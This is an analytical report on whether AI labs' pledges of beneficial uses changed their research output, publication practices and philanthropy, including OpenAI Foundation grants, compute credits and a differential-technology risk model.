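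Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted a paper as a company's if its first author worked there or the company published it on its website. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, divided credit among authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) linked papers to companies by the funders their authors thanked.

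Gaps in the databases also affect the results. OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, has no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected those from the company's website. They did not do this for Meta, and credited it with only 64 papers in more than five years, compared with 369 for Microsoft.

The next step is to sort the papers by topic. Strauss and colleagues did this by keyword, counting a paper as medical if its title or abstract contained words such as "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance". A paper on how proteins fold might well contain none of these words, and so would not be counted as medical.

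A trained classifier can catch more, but it also makes mistakes. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, used one to find which of 309,208 NLP papers addressed any of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include health, education and climate action. Three of the researchers checked 200 papers by hand and agreed with the classifier on 155. The classifier had picked out 69 papers as addressing a goal and the researchers picked out 74, but only 49 papers were on both lists. These errors matter more for a lab that publishes a few dozen papers a year than for a trend across 300,000.

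Researchers must also decide whether to consider authors' motives. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) separates papers that could serve a UN goal from papers whose authors give the goal as a main reason for the work. A paper on efficient routes for factory robots meets the first definition, but meets the second only if its authors mention something like sustainable industry. A company could relabel a lot of existing research as beneficial under the first definition without changing any of it, but would have to add a sentence to each paper to meet the second.

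Once the papers are sorted by topic, the simplest measure is the number in each. But a lab can publish more papers on beneficial uses while they make up a smaller share of its research, as in this invented example.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on health and climate | 20 | 30 |
| All papers | 200 | 400 |
| Share on health and climate | 10% | 7.5% |

Growth in the number of papers on beneficial uses is especially weak evidence of a shift towards them in AI, because the whole field has grown so fast. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

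Counting citations instead of papers can change the answer again. Strauss and colleagues credited five AI companies with nine medical papers, or 0.6% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and six American universities with 53, or 1.5% of theirs. By that measure, the companies neglected medicine. But other researchers had cited the companies' nine papers 1,239 times and the universities' 53 only 880 times. Medical papers received about 1% of each group's citations, so the two groups hardly differed in their share of citations. One or two popular papers may account for most of the companies' total, since there were only nine. Citations also measure how useful a paper is to other researchers, which may have little to do with its value to patients.

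### What companies publish

The most useful recent comparison is by Strauss and colleagues, who examined papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six universities. They counted 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability.

Only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', touched on areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and chatbots' power to persuade. The companies' safety research focused increasingly on alignment and pre-release testing, and less on bias. The researchers attribute this partly to a preoccupation with catastrophic risks and partly to commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its products do may help people sue it.

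These results are only indirect evidence about beneficial uses. A medical paper in this sample may either propose a better way to read scans or warn that a chatbot gives bad advice. The search mostly used terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so it probably missed a lot of work on weather and biology. Google DeepMind also accounts for 63% of the company papers, so any trend for companies is largely a trend at Google.

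Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the two and a half years to July 2024. Their count covers only safety research and, given its age, is now mostly of historical interest. Thirty-one papers were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about working out what happens inside a model. None were about the risks of many AI systems interacting, or about limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. The largest category was also commercially useful, because training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful. Labs may likewise publish most on the beneficial uses that also help their business.

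An older paper, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), compares the range of topics that companies and universities work on. It uses papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into several hundred topics. The researchers measured diversity in three ways, based on how evenly papers are spread across topics, how different the topics are from one another, or both. They repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure.

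Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and AI chips, while papers without company authors more often dealt with medical scans, health care, epidemics, and law and ethics. This was three years before the White House commitments, so it gives a rough baseline for the companies.

The finding that companies' research is narrower is only weakly supported when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were less diverse in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five of the 18 were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon), along with Google and Microsoft. Perhaps competing at the front of the field narrows research, whoever pays for it. In any case, research can be very beneficial and still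 score very low for diversity, as it would at a lab that worked only on malaria.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is a close reading of how researchers justified their work in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project was connected to a need in society, including 4% that did so rigorously, while 68% did not mention society at all. The proportion of papers with corporate authors or funding nearly doubled between 2008–09 and 2018–19, to 79%.

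Birhane and colleagues included university papers and chose the most cited ones, which tend to be about general methods, so their results don't show that companies drove out research on social needs. A better way of recognising images may later help doctors find tumours even if its inventors never mentioned doctors. The results are more useful as a warning that a study relying on authors to state their purpose would miss most of the influential research that turned out to be useful, and that a company could easily influence such a study.

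### Did anything change after July 2023?

Recent studies of papers on social problems don't show whether companies' research has shifted towards beneficial uses. LeFevre and colleagues found that such papers have made up a growing share of NLP research for years, with a particularly sharp rise in the mid-2000s in journals and conferences outside NLP, but they did not separate companies from universities. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) did separate them, but only for one conference in 2020, which is too little to show a trend. University researchers wrote 389 of the conference's 570 papers, about twice as many as industry, and they wrote several times as many as industry on social problems.

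If the labs' share has risen since 2023, the long growth in the field as a whole could explain it. A test would have to check whether the growth rate changed. Coakley and colleagues ran a similar test on a different question. Between 2019 and 2023, leading AI conferences introduced checklists or guidelines to make authors describe their experiments properly. The researchers used language models to check 56,800 papers for seven items, such as whether the authors shared their code, and compared how fast each item was spreading at each conference before and after the change.

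Documentation had improved a great deal, but it was already improving before the checklists. Of the 35 combinations of item and conference, only 15 improved faster afterwards, which is no better than chance. At NeurIPS, for example, the proportion of papers with open code rose by 5.04 percentage points per year before the checklist and 4.91 after it. The exception was descriptions of the hardware used, which take only a sentence or two to write and spread faster after the checklists at all five conferences. So even a formal requirement, far more specific than any beneficial-use pledge, may have changed only the behaviour that took the least effort.

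The same test would work for the pledges. A researcher would calculate the share of each lab's papers on the promised topics in every quarter from about 2018, and fit this line:

share = a + b × (quarters since the start) + c × (quarters since the pledge)

The last term is zero until the pledge, b is the trend before it, and c is how much that trend changed afterwards. A researcher would then fit the same line to university papers and subtract the universities' c from the labs'. Universities made no pledge, but their staff had access to many of the same new methods and could see the same opportunities in medicine.

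A merger and publication delays could both distort the result. In April 2023, three months before the White House commitments, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups. Delaney and colleagues counted Brain's papers only from the merger onwards. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in a test of the pledges it would create a jump in the data close to the date of the commitments. Such a test would have to count the two groups as one throughout. It would also make sense to leave out the first year or so after the pledge, since many papers published then came from projects already under way.

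The labs' own lists of papers are not good enough to show whether research shifted towards beneficial uses. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a study that used a language model to sort publications by title, found that DeepMind's list went back only to 2023, which leaves almost nothing from before the pledge. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page describes its contents as "a selection", so it may leave out relevant papers. The counts are also small. Of the seven items dated from 3 September to 29 November 2026, two (29%) were about predicting or measuring weather, and one more weather paper would have raised that share to 38%.

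Even the larger databases contain few relevant papers, which makes a shift hard to detect. Nine medical papers in just over five years is about 1.7 a year for all five companies together. If that average never changed, about one year in eleven would still have four or more such papers by luck. A researcher could count more papers by including biology, climate and cyber defence, but would then have to decide, ideally before looking at the results, which papers on those topics were beneficial.

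### What the labs no longer publish

The most serious objection to all these methods is that labs choose what to publish. They have more reason to hold back a way of training better chatbots than a model of rainfall. Published papers may therefore make a lab's research look more beneficial than it is, and this bias may grow as the lab becomes more secretive. In the next invented example, a lab does the same research before and after it tightens its publication rules.

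| | Projects each year | Published under old rules | Published under new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and climate | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Everything else | 270 | 270 | 108 |
| Health and climate as a share of papers | | 10% | 20% |

The share on health and climate doubles, although the lab now publishes slightly less about them and has not moved a single researcher.

Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but had changed its policy, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which traces the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain. Strauss and colleagues found signs that both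 companies and universities published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, which they suggest may be due to competition and the lab's new responsibility for the Gemini models.

Google became more secretive about its research at around the same time it signed the White House commitments, so either change could explain a rise in the share of its papers on health after mid-2023. Comparing Google with universities would not separate the two explanations, because universities have not adopted similar publication rules. An embargo by itself can temporarily raise the share of every unaffected topic, because the affected papers are missing for the first six months and then start to appear.

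Other labs have also become less open, at least about their main products. The United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. This doesn't show how many papers they withhold, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish so few that a modest change in publication policy could alter their apparent priorities.

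A researcher could partly avoid the problem by looking at the number of papers on health and climate as well as their share. If that number rose faster than before while the lab published less overall, secrecy about chatbots could not explain the rise. A fall would be ambiguous, because labs can also keep beneficial work secret. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' AI systems to avoid seeming hostile. Such research can help people defend themselves. A lab that hopes to sell medicines also has a reason to withhold its best biology results.

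### AlphaFold

AlphaFold shows how much good a lab can do by publishing. DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it opened a free database of predicted structures, which covered more than 200 million proteins by the following summer. Biologists could look up in seconds a structure that might have taken months or years to work out in a laboratory.

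All of this happened before the White House commitments, so AlphaFold doesn't show what the pledge added. A company that cites it as proof of its commitment to society may still be right about the benefit.

AlphaFold would also be hard to weight properly in a statistical study. Counting papers would give the 2021 article the same weight as any minor paper from that year, while counting citations would make it outweigh nearly everything else, because other researchers have cited it tens of thousands of times. Measured by citations, DeepMind's health research would appear to peak in 2021 and decline just as the pledges were made, even if the lab had done more of it every year since.

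The next major version, AlphaFold 3, came after the pledge and was at first less open. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Scientists could use it only through a website, with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. After many of them protested, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial research. Isomorphic Labs wanted to use the system to develop drugs, which gave Alphabet a commercial reason to restrict it. A count of health papers would not show this difference in access, because the 2021 and 2024 articles would each add one.

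## Do the grant programmes add anything to what the labs do?

Grants from AI companies and their foundations pay for outside work that might not have happened otherwise, but they rarely change how a lab uses its own chips and researchers. The largest programme belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has promised $25 billion and had reportedly approved about $1 billion by December 2026. The money comes from a stake in the company that the Foundation received in a 2025 restructuring. The grants therefore probably result more from that restructuring, and from the regulators who shaped it, than from the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

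### From promise to payment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses then fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The nonprofit reported grants of $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024, and a single employee, in its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. OpenAI signed the White House commitments in mid-2023, so if they affected its giving by the end of 2024, the effect was probably a few million dollars.

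The sums became large only after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. The Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, but set no timetable. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to "invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes, so only part of it counts towards the $25 billion.

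The first awards went to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million for 208 organisations in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million the following year, mostly for health groups. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 nonprofits that received awards in a second round. The largest award with a published total is for scientific data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) puts it at more than $125 million for a first group of nonprofits and universities.

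| Programme | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Promised in October 2025, no timetable |
| All programmes, over one year | At least $1 billion | Promised in March 2026 |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | Awarded in two rounds |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Awarded in October 2026 |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | First awards in September 2026 |

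These amounts can't be added up because they overlap. The 2026 community fund, for example, is part of the $1 billion. The Foundation also launched a programme on Alzheimer's disease in April 2026. It planned to work with research institutions to map how the disease develops, find measurable signs of it for use in clinical trials, and look for existing drugs that might treat it.

Much less is public about payments. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The only figures for 2026 come from press reports. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of grant commitments in the eight months to December and had paid out several hundred million.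 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the same figures but credits them to the tax filing, which can't be right, because the filing ends in December 2025. The figures more likely came from the Foundation.

If those reports are right, the Foundation had approved the promised $1 billion more than three months before the deadline. If "invest" means pay, it had not yet met the pledge. The 2026 community fund and the health data grants account for only about $175 million of the $1 billion. The rest presumably went to Alzheimer's research, AI resilience and smaller projects such as forecasting for farmers. The press obtained the 2025 tax filing only in December 2026, so outsiders may have to wait until late 2027 for a filing that confirms the payments.

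### How much is $1 billion?

A budget of $1 billion a year is small for an organisation this wealthy, attached to a company that spends this much on computing, although it would be enormous for most charities.

| Compared with | Size | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's stake, as valued in October 2025 | $130 billion | 0.8% |
| The stake plus rights to more shares, end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.6% |
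| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | 2% |
| OpenAI's expected spending beyond its income, 2026 | $45 billion | 2.2% |
| OpenAI's reported cloud bill, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 6% |

The $167 billion consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the rise from $130 billion is partly a change in what the total includes. The comparison with the cloud bill overstates the Foundation's relative spending, since it sets grants promised for 2026 and early 2027 against the computing of 2025, and OpenAI has added a lot of capacity since. The $41 million that the Foundation gave in 2025 would have paid OpenAI's cloud bill that year for about 22 hours.

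Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out that the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need at least 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has promised.

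In January 2026, before the OpenAI Foundation promised the $1 billion, Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called its first $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount of money". But there are practical reasons for a slow start. The OpenAI Foundation had one employee in 2024 and could hardly have chosen $6.5 billion worth of good projects two years later. In August 2026 it still described its team as small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including one to run the grant-making operation.

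The Foundation also holds little of its wealth in cash, as Dobler (2026) stresses in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation*. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. To pay for hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, it must have sold or borrowed against some of its stake in OpenAI, or received cash from the company or another donor. Selling shares should become easier if OpenAI goes public, and the company filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. If OpenAI keeps its value, the Foundation could eventually spend roughly $130 billion, but until the company goes public, that figure is a poor guide to what the Foundation could spend this year.

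### Why a grant need not move a chip

Suppose the Foundation sells $100 million of its OpenAI shares to an investor and gives the money to a university, which hires biologists and buys equipment. OpenAI still has the same cash, chips and researchers, and only the ownership of its shares has changed. If OpenAI had given the $100 million itself, it would have had less to spend on data centres, but that sum is less than 1% of its 2025 cloud bill.

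($100 million is 0.6% of $16.3 billion.)

Other grants can still add a lot. The University of North Carolina plans to use the Foundation's money to measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells, and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, across hundreds of tumours. Scientists who design personalised cancer vaccines now have to infer much of this from genetic sequences. Another recipient, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep private, so that others can avoid the same mistakes. A third, OpenADMET, is collecting data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and will run open competitions to predict how they behave.

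These projects may well have gone unfunded without the grants. Mahajan and Trefethen chose to focus on data because a single institution may not have enough reason to pay for a dataset that everyone can use. A drug company that published its failures, for example, would mainly be helping its competitors. The recipients might have found other donors, but probably not all of them would have done so quickly.

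AI companies also stand to gain from the data. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories, and Mahajan and Trefethen cite the archive as an example to follow. OpenAI sells general-purpose models to drug companies, and those models should become more useful as public data improves. Its rivals' models should too, so OpenAI gets only part of the benefit.

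The community grants are further from anything a lab does. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) lists dance companies and news organisations among the recipients. A youth orchestra in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. It proposed to look into an app that would match a conductor's comments to the relevant moments in a rehearsal recording. OpenAI's researchers would be unlikely to build that, so the money almost certainly added something, though the project has little to do with curing diseases.

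A few people have moved from the company to the Foundation. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, now leads the AI resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, formerly a vice president at the company, leads the work with civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, came from another grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. OpenAI has therefore lost at least one senior technical person to the Foundation, but far fewer people than would make up a research team.

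One restructuring term could do much more. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's business must give the Foundation, "without compensation", the services and resources the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, including AI models, research and employees. If they can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The business also can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The 2023 and 2024 pledges gave nobody a comparable right to a lab's resources.

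The terms do not mention raw computing power for training, but anyone who uses OpenAI's models is using its chips. Even 1% of OpenAI's compute would be worth about $300 million a year, more than the two community funds and the first health data grants combined. If the Foundation asked for that much on behalf of Alzheimer's researchers, the company would have to supply it or persuade the Foundation's board that the request was unreasonable.

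The weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the restructuring, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026. The other nine would have to make any demand on the charity's behalf while also being directors of the business that must meet it. The company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require it to disclose how much the Foundation asks for or gets.

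California regulators treated nonprofit health insurers differently from OpenAI when they became for-profit companies in the 1990s, requiring them to put their charitable assets into new foundations with separate boards. A separate OpenAI foundation would find it easier to challenge the company and to sell its shares in it. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the existing foundation at least to diversify its investments in case AI companies lose their value. But a fully separate foundation might not have obtained a right to use OpenAI's models and staff.

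### What the law required

The Foundation is rich more because of regulators than because of any voluntary pledge. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but kept the nonprofit in control after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to serve, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, in which the state hired its own financial adviser to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal.

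Charity law also bars the Foundation from paying dividends to OpenAI's investors and requires it to use its assets for its charitable purpose. But that purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which is almost as loose as the pledges. The accomplishments listed in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return include an early look at Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and free access to one of the company's models. On that view, running OpenAI is itself a charitable activity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that it is as important to ask whether the product serves humanity as to ask what happens to the money.

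Neither charity law nor the terms with California set a sum or a date for grants. The Foundation therefore chose the amounts and timing itself, and chose Alzheimer's over malaria, so its voluntary promises could have made some difference. A public promise of $1 billion within a year gives staff a target and makes a shortfall embarrassing, and approvals seem to have reached the target early. But Taylor presented the figure as what the Foundation expected to do, so the promise may simply have been an announcement of its budget. The same doubt applies to the emissions targets that companies met.

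The smaller community fund has a clearer history. While OpenAI was negotiating over the restructuring, it set up a temporary commission of nonprofit and labour leaders, including the union organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise it on philanthropy. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in response to the commission's recommendations, and the Foundation awarded all of it within about a year. This is unusually good evidence that outside pressure led to spending, although the pressure came from the attorneys general, the coalition and Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission at the same time.

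The Foundation can also give more when OpenAI succeeds commercially, because its stake is then worth more, as Taylor has argued. This gives the Foundation a reason not to ask for anything that would slow the business. A 1% rise in the stake's value adds $1.3 billion or more, which exceeds a year of grants. A director who cared only about the grant budget might therefore reasonably leave all of OpenAI's compute on its most profitable uses.

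### What the other companies give

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have no foundation of this kind, and their programmes mix cash, staff time and free use of their own products. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, dates from 2005, so it can't be a result of the pledges. In November 2024 it announced $20 million in cash for academic and nonprofit scientists using AI, plus $2 million in cloud credits. It also lends Google employees to nonprofits full-time for up to six months. Google gives up more this way than it would by making a grant from an endowment, because an engineer on loan to a charity can't work on Gemini.

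Microsoft made the largest pledge, promising in July 2025 to give schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion over five years. The figure combines cash with AI and cloud technology, so outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft will spend. Like its earlier AI for Earth and AI for Health programmes, this one gives recipients technology that Microsoft also sells.

Anthropic mostly supports researchers by giving them access to its models. Its AI for Science programme, which opened in 2025, offers them up to $20,000 each in credits for Claude over six months. The credits may let a small laboratory try a method it otherwise wouldn't, but even if fifty researchers received the full amount, the resulting $1 million in credits would use only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute.

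All these companies also contributed to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government programme that began in January 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and models. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and AI's effects on society, and up to $250,000 for colleges that mainly serve minority students. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

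The pilot is one of the few cases in which companies put compute towards the purposes they had named in the White House commitments, and it came only six months after the first seven signed. But the government had asked for it, so the request may have mattered more than the pledge. The amounts were also modest. Microsoft's $20 million in credits would rent about 1,140 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, and probably fewer at Microsoft's actual cloud prices.

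Some newer programmes are harder to classify. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science, promised a combined $15 million in "funding and resources" for mathematicians who check research done by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI, which pledged $5 million of this, had a collection of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at the time, so it was partly funding checks that its own output had made necessary.

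### What a credit costs the company that gives it

A company that gives away $10 million in credits usually reports $10 million, their value at list price. Its own cost is normally lower, because some recipients never use all their credits and the list price includes a profit margin and a contribution to research that the company has already paid for. In this invented example, recipients use 60% of the credits, and running the model costs the company 40% of the list price.

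| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced value of the credits | $10 million |
| Value of the credits that recipients use | $6 million |
| Cost to the company of running the models | $2.4 million |
| Profit if recipients later buy $4 million of use at list price | $2.4 million |

Those later purchases would cover the company's whole cost, and any beyond them would bring in profit. The grant would be a sensible marketing decision, and the company could still truthfully describe it as a $10 million gift to science. Announcements that say "up to" need a further discount because they state only a maximum. For example, EconoTimes reports "up to $25 million" in credits for OpenAI's cyber defence model.

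When a lab has too few chips to serve all its paying customers, every hour of free use displaces an hour it could have sold, and the cost of credits approaches the list price. If free users only fill capacity that would otherwise sit idle at night, they cost little more than the electricity. OpenAI was short of compute between 2023 and 2025, so credits from those years may have cost it more than the table shows.

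The credits can be worth more or less to the recipient than their list price. A researcher given $20,000 in cash could hire a student, buy laboratory supplies or pay for a competitor's model, and might spend no more than $3,000 on Claude. Claude credits can't be used for anything else. But for someone with a good use for the model and no budget, they could be worth far more than their price.

Credits can also build a market, as discounts can, because switching takes effort once people have written their software around one company's model. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this problem in its community fund by giving recipients unrestricted cash, so they can choose any company's tools or none. Its $50 million programme with the Rockefeller Foundation, announced in October 2026, is closer to a sales opportunity. It invites cities to propose ways of improving public services with "frontier AI solutions",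 which only a few companies can supply. A city that builds its benefits office around such a system could be a paying customer for decades, whether or not it picks OpenAI's model.

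## Which beneficial uses would reduce risk?

A beneficial use of AI reduces the risk of a catastrophe if it makes a protective technology arrive earlier relative to the danger it protects against. Many of the uses named in the pledges would not do this. A better treatment for dementia would help millions of people, but it would not make an engineered pandemic less likely. A company could therefore keep its pledge and do far more good than it otherwise would have, without reducing the worst risks.

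This thinking comes from differential technology development, the idea that people should speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. It predates the pledges by two decades and applies to governments and charities as much as to AI companies.

### Why the order of inventions matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He began by arguing that even if a technology is banned, somebody will probably develop it if it is feasible and could make a lot of money, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves and spread through nature, because a single breach could be fatal.

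Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them, though they might do good in other ways.

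In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the idea of differential technology development to explore how the dangers depend on when advanced AI arrives relative to other technologies, according to Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, also discusses Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. Even if that is true, the order in which they obtain these capabilities may still be open. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. Had vaccines come first, they would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived.

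*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Sandberg co-wrote, sorts risk-reducing technologies into three types. Most of the examples in the table come from Sandberg's chapter.

| Type | How it reduces risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at power plants, electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines, seat belts |
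| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer |

These types overlap. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but one could just as well call them a safety technology.

Solar power suggests that steady support can make a technology available sooner. Researchers and investors kept improving it while it was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. In a more recent example, the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put quantum-resistant encryption in place before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break nearly all the encryption now in use.

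In the published version of their paper, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that the approach could inform corporate social responsibility measures as well as government funding and regulation. Beneficial-use pledges are a form of corporate social responsibility, but the White House, G7 and Seoul pledges don't mention the order in which capabilities should arrive.

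### A worked example

Suppose that in year 4 AI systems become able to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and that a defence against such attacks is ready in year 9. In each year between, there is a 3% chance that somebody causes a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five years safely is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or 85.9%, which leaves a 14.1% risk of catastrophe. In general:

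risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(D − H)

Here p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H is the year the harmful capability arrives, and D is the year the defence arrives. The table shows how different projects would change the result.

| Project | Harmful capability | Defence | Exposed years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 9 | 5 | 14.1% |
| Brings the defence forward three years | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 | 5.9% |
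| Brings the harmful capability forward one year | Year 3 | Year 9 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Improves health but moves neither date | Year 4 | Year 9 | 5 | 14.1% |
| Brings both forward one year | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 | 14.1% |

The health project might save ten million lives, but the risk would stay at 14.1%. Delaying the harmful capability by three years would reduce the risk to 5.9%, and so would bringing the defence forward by three years.

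The example assumes one danger and one defence, each arriving on a known date. The yearly risk is zero before the harmful capability arrives, stays at 3% however many people get hold of it, and drops back to zero as soon as the defence is ready. The risk in any year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years.

The 3% is an illustration, and it is probably high for pandemics. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports a long forecasting tournament in which the median subject expert gave an 8% chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.3% a year. At that rate, the risk is 1.5% over five years without the defence and 0.6% over two. Bringing the defence forward three years still removes about three-fifths of the risk, but the total is much smaller.

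Real defences are rarely perfect. If the defence only cuts the yearly risk from 3% to 1%, the total risk from year 4 to year 20 is 23.1%, and bringing the defence forward three years lowers it to 18.3%. That is a reduction of about five percentage points, compared with about eight for a perfect defence. People also have to use the defence. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them, and Sandberg notes that it may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

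The two dates may also depend on each other. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a risky technology that can become safe over time, and assumes that making it safe is harder once it is widely used. If that is true, releasing a harmful capability early would also delay the defence, and the third row of the table understates the damage.

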